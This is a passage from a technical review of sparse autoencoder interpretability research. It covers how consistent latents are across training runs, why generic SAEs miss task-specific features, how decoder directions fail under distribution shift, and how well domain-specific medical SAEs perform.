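Overlap also depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs and in those with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. A shared seed can also inflate overlap. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs used the same seed, so some of the similarity between those SAEs may come from their common starting weights.

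### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at individual latents by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active, and learned from a billion tokens of web text. The order of the data was again fixed. For each latent in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar decoder direction:

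$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they came back in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they came back in at most 5%.

On general text, removing some of the stable latents harmed explained variance and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio roughly made up for the lower activity of unstable latents, which were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But these effects are averaged over general text, and a latent with little effect there could still matter a lot for one task.

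An SAE can have unstable latents without losing information. The unstable latents in one run covered much the same region of activation space as those in another, even though few of the directions matched. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in another run only about 25% of the time. Twenty directions in one plane overlap so much that many different sets can describe the same activations, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns.

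They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model. But it matters for task circuits. Two SAEs could both keep the information about the order of the names in an IOI prompt but split it among different latents, and one-to-one matching would then wrongly suggest that the information was lost.

The design of the SAE affected stability, but usually at some cost in reconstruction:

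| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The unstable share fell as training of the TopK SAEs increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but levelled off at about 8%.

The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still received automatic descriptions that scored well. This drop therefore showed a difference between the trained and untrained models that the descriptions might not have shown.

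### Average similarity and rare latents

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to report consistency routinely, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They also paired latents one to one, but then averaged the similarities:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|\cos\big(d_j, d'_{\pi(j)}\big)\big|$$

Here $\pi$ is a pairing of the $m$ latents in one SAE with those in the other. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents and trained on 500 million Pile tokens, scored about 0.80 across three runs.

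The average similarity in Song and colleagues' study isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of latents with a similarity above 0.7. If every latent had a partner with a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 but that share would be zero. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, used a narrower SAE and trained it on the residual stream instead of an MLP block. Still, 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so their SAEs were probably more consistent than Paulo and Belrose's.

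Consistency depended strongly on how often a latent was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This is a problem for finding a narrow task's features in a single generic SAE, because latents specific to the task will seldom be active on web text. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, in which some frequently active latents had no match either. A task SAE might learn the task's features more consistently, since they are common in its training text, but Song and colleagues didn't test this.

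In their comparison, TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU SAEs, which had many rarely active latents that lowered the average. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite, so it seems unwise to assume that either design is generally more consistent.

Song and colleagues also used artificial data to check whether disagreement between runs means that the SAEs are wrong. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because the spare latents gave each SAE several acceptable ways to represent the same feature. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, similarity to the true features was 0.75 and similarity between runs was 0.60. Low agreement can therefore come from too many latents as well as too few.

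### Run-to-run variation depends on the text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *FaithfulSAE* why the effect of the seed measured on one text may not apply to others. They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each of several texts, including the model's own output, generated without a prompt, and three collections of instructions and answers. For each text, they measured the share of latents that matched one to one with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7.

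| Training text | Shared latents, Pythia 1.4B | Shared latents, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN instructions | 61.1% | 12.8% |

On Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained on the model's own output shared more than twice as many latents as those trained on FLAN. Cho and colleagues attribute this gap to FLAN being unlike the text the model learned from. That may be part of the explanation, but on four of five other models, SAEs trained on the Pile or on FineWeb, a large web collection, overlapped more than those trained on the model's output. The researchers suggest their generated text wasn't varied enough.

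Overlap differed little between web collections. On GPT-2 Small, it was 54.1% for the Pile and 52.1% for FineWeb, and with only one pair of SAEs per text, we can't tell whether this gap is due to chance. Overlap varied far more between models, falling to about 10% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the layer, SAE width and learning rate also differed.

### More data makes latents easier to reproduce

The amount of training data is another possible reason for a difference. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of FineWeb and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used three language models and four SAE designs, and applied the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

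| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, though most latents weren't shared. An SAE can therefore appear fully trained by the usual scores well before its individual latents have stabilized.

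These numbers might be lower if the SAEs had different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs (e.g. latent 2782 matches latent 2782). That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had unrelated starting weights, so they probably started from the same ones. If so, the experiment separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the seed, but it doesn't measure how well independent runs agree.

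The choice of activations mattered even when the number of tokens was the same. The researchers compared random selection with a method that picks activations far apart from one another. At 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the second method raised the average length of the selected activations by 29%. Across all the models, it gave better scores for automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. All these activations came from the same web text. Changing the text may also affect an SAE by changing how large or varied the activations are, not only by adding new subjects.

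### SAEs with frozen random parts

A high score can also come from parts of an SAE that learned nothing from the text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) measures this with three kinds of partly random SAE. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, so training can only change when and how strongly the latents are active. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and training changes the thresholds and the decoder. In a soft-frozen decoder, training can move each direction but must keep its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more.

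The researchers trained all the versions on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | Detecting a concept from one latent | Editing one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 43.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
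| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions also scored nearly the same for the fully trained SAE (0.90) and the soft-frozen one (0.88). These detection scores are accuracies, and guessing would give 0.50.

The fully frozen versions did much worse on reconstruction and clearly worse on editing. Matching the random decoder directions to the spread of the model's activations raised explained variance to 57% but didn't improve editing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

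The soft-frozen SAE came closest to the trained one, but it isn't really random. A similarity limit of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. If all of that pointed towards a real feature, the latent's similarity to the feature could reach about 0.6, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. A stricter limit of 0.95 leaves less than 10% free. Explained variance then fell to 69%, but editing still scored 0.68 and detection 0.64, so the extra freedom under the 0.8 limit doesn't fully explain the result.

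When comparing training texts, a task SAE could score well because its encoder has adapted to the task, even if its decoder directions are no better than random ones. In the frozen-decoder control on IOI, which tested this possibility, the learned directions made a large difference.

In the repeated runs, the seed also affected some scores much more than others. For the fully trained SAE in the table, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 percentage points for explained variance, 0.026 for detection and 0.049 for editing. If the SAEs on Qwen varied by similar amounts, the 6-point gaps that Kissane and colleagues found would be far too large for the seed to explain. The comparison of more than 32 latents with one is less certain because it depends on a particular latent in a single run.

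### Controls for a fair test

Before crediting a difference to the training text, researchers should train several SAEs on each text and compare the gap with the variation between seeds. With $n$ SAEs per text and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

With three SAEs per text and a standard deviation of 0.049, as in the editing test, the standard error of the difference between two texts' means is 0.04. The gap would have to be about 0.11 to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test. For explained variance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a gap of about 0.2 points would be enough. With only one SAE per text, we can't estimate how much SAEs trained on the same text vary.

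When comparing SAEs trained on different texts, researchers should match the model, layer, SAE design, width, L0 and number of training tokens. They should also test every SAE on both texts, to catch any that perform poorly on both. If the text and the model both change, researchers need SAEs for all four combinations of text and model to separate their effects.

Testing whether two texts produce different latents requires comparing the overlap between SAEs trained on different texts with the overlap among SAEs trained on each text. Suppose two Pile SAEs share 42% of their latents, while a Pile SAE and a chat-log SAE share 35%. The change of text would then account for only 7 percentage points of the 65% that don't match. All the SAEs need different seeds, because shared starting weights could increase the overlap between SAEs trained on different texts.

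Changing the seed doesn't capture all the variation due to chance. Paulo and Belrose kept the data and its order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their results leave out variation from the particular passages an SAE sees. Some of the repeated runs should therefore use a fresh sample of the same kind of text. This matters most for task SAEs, which may train on only a few thousand prompts.

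Training an SAE on each text with its decoder frozen at random directions would show how much of the gap between texts comes from the encoder alone. If the gap is just as large as it is with trained decoders, the task-specific text has probably improved how the SAE selects latents, and there would be little reason to say it added the task's features to the dictionary.

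## Why does training on general text leave task features out?

An SAE's training loss is an average, so a latent that matters on very few tokens barely lowers it. This is the simplest reason for a generic SAE to lack a task's features. Researchers have also proposed that strong features may crowd out weak ones, that activations may lie along different directions on the task's text, and that part of the error may not come from missing features. A wider dictionary would help with only some of these causes.

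### How much one latent lowers the loss

Suppose a feature occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $s$ and in a direction perpendicular to every other feature. Without a latent for it, the squared error on each of those tokens includes $s^2$. With a latent of strength $f$, the standard ReLU loss has $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$ instead, which is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

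$$p\,\Big(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2$$

as long as $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. A weaker feature gets no latent, however common it is. If there are too few latents for the rest, the best SAE uses them for the features with the highest values of this expression.

Changing the training text can greatly change $p$. Suppose the signal for the order of the names in an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt is active on one web token in a million, but on half the activations in a task SAE's training set. A latent for it then lowers the task SAE's loss 500,000 times as much as it lowers the loss of an SAE trained on web text. If we ignore the penalty, the signal would have to be about 700 times stronger on web text to make up for its rarity.

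Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing $m$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $m_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(m_i), \qquad \sum_i m_i = m$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it is present. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that the features' directions don't overlap, neither of which is quite true of real models. If every feature is simply on or off and equally strong, one latent is enough for each, and the best SAE covers the $m$ most common features. This fits the link that Templeton and colleagues found between a concept's frequency and its chance of having a latent.

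### Latents spent on feature manifolds

Some features have more than one dimension. For example, language models represent the days of the week roughly in a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold and show that an SAE can keep lowering its loss by "tiling" the manifold with more and more latents, each active on a smaller part. When they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. In a real SAE, latents used this way would not be available for rarer features.

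To see how serious this could be, suppose the loss on each feature falls as $m_i^{-\beta}$, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best division of latents, one more latent must lower the loss equally wherever it goes, so $m_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. The number of features $F$ that get at least one latent then grows as

$$F \propto m \;\;\text{if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad F \propto m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \;\;\text{if } \beta < \alpha$$

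In the second case, common manifolds take up a growing share of the dictionary. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either on or off. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because it used nearly all its other latents on the manifold.

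Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, low enough to cause trouble. But when the points varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They consider the second setup more realistic because features in real models vary in strength.

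Their estimate of $\alpha$ is also doubtful. In a few Gemma Scope SAEs, they found that a latent's activation frequency fell as a power of its rank, with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, which is the harmless case. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the underlying features.

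They also looked for latents with nearly the same decoder direction, which should be common if many latents tile one small manifold. Gemma Scope SAEs had few such latents. In some SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE they checked, those neighbours were dead.

Later work suggests that this last test can miss tiling. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five SAE designs on 500 million tokens of the Pile, using activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. For known manifolds such as years, colours and temperatures, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance the group explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the group had as many latents as the manifold has dimensions, whereas it would have levelled off at that point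 if the SAE represented the manifold compactly.

On the years manifold, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, active every ten years, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this pattern "dilution" because many partly redundant latents represent what a few could. Latents for the same manifold often had dissimilar decoder directions, so the lack of near-duplicates in Gemma Scope doesn't rule out tiling. These results show that real SAEs use more latents on manifolds than they need to, but not how many rarer features are left without latents as a result.

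### Strong features crowd out weak ones

Frequency can't explain every gap in coverage. Makelov and colleagues examined the Name Mover head whose task SAEs had latents for most indirect objects but few subjects. The prompts draw both from the same names, so the names should be no rarer in one role than in the other. The gap seems to arise because the supervised vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects.

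To test the effect of length, the researchers weakened the stronger feature and trained new SAEs on the altered activations:

$$a' = a - c\,u_{\mathrm{IO}}, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1$$

Here $u_{\mathrm{IO}}$ is the supervised vector for the prompt's indirect object. As $c$ rose, the SAEs had features for fewer of the indirect objects and more of the subjects. Nothing about the subjects had changed, so this is good evidence that the stronger indirect-object features had been crowding out the weaker subject features.

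They also reproduced the effect with artificial activations. Each was the sum of two random vectors, one from a set for indirect objects and one from a set for subjects. The vectors in the two sets differed only in average length, which matched the real head. SAEs easily learned a latent for every longer vector but had more trouble with the shorter ones. This result counted a vector as learned only if a latent matched it with an F1 of 0.9. At lower thresholds the gap shrank and eventually disappeared, so the SAEs had latents for the shorter vectors too, but those latents were less exact.

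The formula for a single latent shows one way a small difference in strength can become a large difference in coverage. With strengths of 3 and 2.5 and $\lambda = 4$, the gains are $(3-2)^2 = 1$ and $(2.5-2)^2 = 0.25$, so the stronger feature's latent gives four times the gain. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because cutting it to a fifth of its best value in the real head reduced the number of matching latents for both roles.

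These experiments all used task SAEs, but a generic SAE faces the same problem with features that are also rare.

### One concept, many latents

Makelov and colleagues also asked why task SAEs for this head split the order of the names among so many latents. They compared SAEs trained with different seeds and prompt samples, and found that these latents were more similar across SAEs than chance would predict, so overfitting to one training run can't fully explain the split.

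Their simulation suggests that splitting can lower the loss even with unlimited data. The artificial activations have 100 dimensions and come from two groups:

$$a = \pm\mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert\mu\rVert = 2, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The concept is the sign, which is easy to recover because the two groups are more than 95% separable. An ideal SAE for a human reader would have two latents, one for each sign. But the concept accounts for only 4 of the 104 units of average squared length, and the rest is random variation that two latents can barely reconstruct. A dictionary of 1,000 latents with directions drawn at random from the same distribution (apart from their scale) can approximate some of that variation too. It had a lower total loss than the best two-latent SAE at every penalty tested, up to the point where the two latents were hardly ever active.

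In such a case, searching over small groups of latents might still find the concept, but swapping only two latents probably won't control it.

### A dictionary that points the wrong way

The explanations so far concern how an SAE divides its latents on one kind of text. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that when the text changes after the SAE is trained, the model uses a different subspace, meaning a different set of main directions, but the SAE's dictionary still points along the old ones.

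Their account starts with the second-moment matrix, which they compute for the general text and again for the new text:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top\big]$$

The $r$ directions with the largest average squared activation span what they call the active subspace. Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{gen}}$ and $\Pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ be the projections onto this subspace for the two kinds of text, and let $\Pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ be the projection onto the $r$ main directions of the decoder. A projection keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace and removes the rest. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the decoder's subspace and the new text's:

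$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\mathrm{new}} - \Pi_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_F$$

The norm with subscript $F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide, and at most $\sqrt{2r}$.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how far the active subspace can move:

$$\lVert \Pi_{\mathrm{new}} - \Pi_{\mathrm{gen}} \rVert_F \;\le\; \frac{2}{g_{\mathrm{gen}}}\,\lVert M_{\mathrm{new}} - M_{\mathrm{gen}} \rVert_F$$

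Here $g_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the difference between the average squared activation along the $r$-th main direction and along the next one. The subspace spanned by the top $r$ directions can move far only if the second moments change a lot or $g_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is small.

The second bound relates the gap to reconstruction. Let $\mathcal{L}(\Pi)$ be the average squared error from keeping only the part of the new activations inside a subspace. Then

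$$\frac{g_{\mathrm{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\mathrm{dec}}) - \mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\mathrm{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\eta_1 - \eta_n}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_n$ are the largest and smallest average squared activations along the main directions of the new text. The middle part is the extra error from using the decoder's subspace instead of the best one, and it grows roughly with the square of the gap.

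In a two-dimensional example with $r = 1$, the average squared activation on general text is 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, and the decoder's main direction is horizontal. On the new text, the activation pattern is rotated by 30 degrees.

- The gap is $\sqrt{2}\,\sin 30^\circ \approx 0.71$.
- The second moments change by 2.12 and $g_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is 3, so the first bound allows a gap of up to 1.41, twice the real one.
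- Projecting onto the new main direction leaves an error of 1, while projecting onto the horizontal axis leaves 1.75. The extra error is 0.75, which equals both limits of the second bound. (The two limits always coincide in two dimensions.)

But an SAE can use more than $r$ directions. One with latents pointing both ways along both axes could reconstruct the turned activations perfectly, though it would need two active latents for most of them. A dictionary that had turned with the data could often get close with one. A change of direction therefore harms a real SAE mainly by making the activations less sparse in its dictionary, which the second bound doesn't measure.

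The measurements on real models also fit SAEs poorly. The account assumes that the decoder's subspace is close to the general text's active subspace. With $r = 64$, where the largest possible gap is 11.31, Lim and colleagues report these distances for GPT-2 Small:

| Distance from the decoder's subspace to | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| General text (OpenWebText) | 9.76 | 5.89 |
| Recent web pages | 9.75 | 6.17 |
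| Financial filings | 10.98 | 9.79 |
| Prompts meant to cause hallucinations | 10.95 | 9.97 |

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reconstructs an MLP block's output from the block's input. For transcoders, the gap clearly grows when the text changes a lot. The SAE's decoder was already far from the main directions of its own training text. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would be about 10.8 apart, so the distance had little room to grow.

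### Repairing the decoder

Lim and colleagues use their account to design a repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE). It changes only the decoder, so the same latents are active with the same strengths as before. It has two steps:

1. Find the active subspace of the new text from unlabelled activations, and rotate the decoder's main directions into it while changing the dictionary as little as possible.
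2. Refit the decoder by ridge regression, so that the existing latent strengths reconstruct the new activations well. Penalties keep the result close to the rotated dictionary and mostly inside the new subspace.

Both steps have exact solutions, so the repair needs no gradient training. The second step uses about 2,000 activations, and the whole repair takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B. The results below are for TopK SAEs and show how much the model's loss changed when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. The retrained SAEs were trained from scratch on 100 million tokens of the new text.

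| Model and new text | Original SAE | Retrained SAE | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recent web pages | 0.0185 | 0.0375 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0037 |
| GPT-2, hallucination prompts | 0.0406 | 0.0300 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia, recent web pages | 0.0216 | 0.0563 | 0.0207 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 0.0170 | 0.0261 | 0.0098 |
| Pythia, hallucination prompts | 0.0252 | 0.0209 | 0.0163 |

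GAE did best in every row, though the original SAEs did not do badly by this measure. GAE also beat them on comprehensiveness, a causal test that measures how far the model's logit falls when the 32 most important latents are removed. On financial filings, GPT-2's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.67 to 0.81. The gains were very small for a public SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, where the loss change fell from 0.065 to 0.060. The researchers tuned GAE's settings separately for each kind of text, using the same loss and comprehensiveness scores on held-out samples.

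GAE's success would support the rotation account if the rotation produced the improvement. Lim and colleagues tested the steps separately on a GPT-2 transcoder with the hallucination prompts:

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | not stated |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Both (GAE) | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

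Closing the gap completely made comprehensiveness much worse. Refitting alone left most of the gap but achieved about 90% of GAE's improvement in loss and half of its improvement in comprehensiveness. A large gap evidently isn't the main reason the original transcoder did badly, though the rotation helps as a starting point for the refit.

The refit left the encoder unchanged, so the existing latents must already have carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the new text on average, but their decoder directions were wrong for that text. The same could be true of some task features, but the researchers didn't test a narrow task like IOI. The second moments they used also include the mean activation, so on IOI prompts the strongest direction would largely reflect what all the prompts share rather than the differences between prompts that the circuit uses.

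### Linear and nonlinear error

One can also start from the error term and ask what it consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split it by fitting a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation:

$$a - \hat a = \underbrace{B a}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(a - \hat a - B a)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The experiment used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs on about 247,000 activations from the Pile. The matrix, along with a constant, was fitted on 150,000 of these activations and tested on the rest. The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

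The split is useful because a feature with no latent should mostly end up in the linear part. If its direction $y$ is perpendicular to the other features, then $y y^\top a$ is exactly what the SAE left out, and this is a linear function of $a$. Errors that the SAE introduces itself are different. For example, a latent may stay off when its feature is weak, and no linear function can reproduce that threshold. Engels and colleagues therefore model the error as

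$$a - \hat a = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat w_i \hat y_i\big)}_{\text{errors on learned features}} + \underbrace{D(a)}_{\text{dense remainder}}$$

where $w_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, hats mark the SAE's estimates, and $D(a)$ is anything that isn't a sparse sum of directions. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense remainder, and the nonlinear error mostly of errors on learned features.

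As the SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed about the same in the middle layers of the Gemma models and fell somewhat in other layers. This pattern is consistent with the extra latents representing features that smaller SAEs missed. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Shrinkage alone, though a simpler explanation, doesn't account for the linear part. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1 rather than the observed 0.5 or so.

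Direct comparisons of the linear and nonlinear error show smaller differences. The researchers took an SAE for Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The nonlinear SAE's latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear error therefore still has a good deal of structure that an SAE can learn. It also affects the model's performance, since each type of error raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

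The researchers also tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. Choosing the active latents with a slower search instead of the encoder lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model could predict 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part.

All these results are averages over general text, so we don't know which part of the error contains the order of the names in an IOI prompt. One could find out by adding each part back to the reconstruction on IOI prompts and checking which restores the logit difference. O'Neill and colleagues analyzed the error of medical SAEs in a similar way.

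### What a wider dictionary could fix

A wider autoencoder should help most with features that are missing because they are rare, though progress is slower if many of the new latents go to common manifolds. With the earlier values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, finding ten times as many features would take about 27 times as many latents. Training on the task's own text makes these features common, so most of the extra latents are not needed.

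Weak features benefit much less from a larger dictionary. In the Name Mover head, increasing the number of latents from 1,024 to 8,192 at the best penalty raised the share of subjects with a matching latent only from 5% to 10%. Extra latents could make splitting worse, since in the simulation with two groups, a large dictionary can lower its loss by dividing a simple concept across several latents.

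A wider dictionary doesn't correct decoder directions that are wrong for new text. In a small artificial network, Lim and colleagues varied the number of latents from half to 32 times the number of dimensions, and at every size the decoder's main directions drifted away from those of the new text. A sample of the new text is more useful, even if one uses it only to refit the decoder.

The nonlinear error in middle layers also seems unlikely to disappear as autoencoders get wider, if the trend that Engels and colleagues found continues. The error does fall when more latents are active at once. But in artificial data that Bhalla and colleagues built from known manifolds, allowing too many active latents spread each manifold over a larger, more redundant group of latents, so the latents may become harder to interpret as reconstruction improves.

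## Does training on a narrower domain close the gap, and at what cost?

Training an SAE on text from one domain usually improves its reconstruction of that domain a lot, even with far less data than a generic SAE needs. Retraining the whole dictionary on the domain makes it much worse on other text. Adding a small second SAE does little harm there but improves reconstruction of the domain less. Nearly all the experiments measure reconstruction over a whole domain, so they provide little direct evidence about task circuits.

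### SAEs trained on medical questions

O'Neill and colleagues compared medical SAEs with Gemma Scope's, which are among the best public SAEs. The medical SAEs' training text combines six collections of medical questions, with about 195,000 examples and 50 million tokens. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of medical entrance exam questions. All the examples follow the same format, with a question, its answer options, the right answer and sometimes an explanation.

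The medical SAEs use the JumpReLU architecture, as Gemma Scope's do, and were trained on residual stream activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Those for the 9B model have about 16,000 to 1 million latents and a target L0 of 20 to 650. Each medical SAE was trained on about 1% as many tokens as the smallest Gemma Scope run.

Explained variance was about 15% to 20% higher than Gemma Scope's at every L0, though the researchers don't specify whether they mean percentage points. Loss recovered was also consistently higher, but they plot it without listing the values and use the lenient zero-ablation baseline. Neither set of SAEs had much shrinkage, so shrinkage doesn't explain the difference.

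The researchers scored interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from examples, then checking how well the description predicted whether the latent would be active on other passages. The medical SAE had higher F1 scores overall, but it also had more latents, about 65,000 compared with about 32,000 in the Gemma Scope SAE. The test used passages from the training collection and skipped any latent with fewer than 250 examples, so it provides little evidence about the rarest concepts.

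O'Neill and colleagues list examples of medical and Gemma Scope latents. The average F1 is about 0.95 in both lists, but the subjects differ. The medical latents include infectious mononucleosis (F1 of 1.00), taste sensations (0.94) and fractures of the femur (1.00), while the Gemma Scope latents include the word "often" (0.98), forms of "get" (0.99) and the articles "a" and "an" (0.94). One of the medical latents responds to the fragment "lapse" in words such as "prolapse" rather than to a medical concept.

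The researchers also split each SAE's error into linear and nonlinear parts, as Engels and colleagues did for generic SAEs. A linear map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, which suggests that they miss fewer of the features in medical text.

The researchers also report that, after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction, more variance stayed unexplained for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope. Suppose the medical SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and Gemma Scope leaves 35%, and the linear maps account for 2 points for the medical SAE and 20 for Gemma Scope. The remainders are then 18% and 15%, so Gemma Scope with a linear correction would reconstruct medical text better than the medical SAE with its own. The reported finding is hard to interpret because it doesn't fit the paper's description elsewhere of the medical SAEs' nonlinear remainder as smaller.

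### How much of the gain is medical?

An SAE can explain much more of the variance on exam questions just by learning their format. Suppose the format accounts for 20% of the variance and the medical content for 80%. A generic SAE that explains half of the format variance and 65% of the content variance explains $10 + 52 = 62\%$ of the total. A second SAE that explains all of the format variance and the same share of the content variance explains $20 + 52 = 72\%$, a gain of 10 points with no new medical features.

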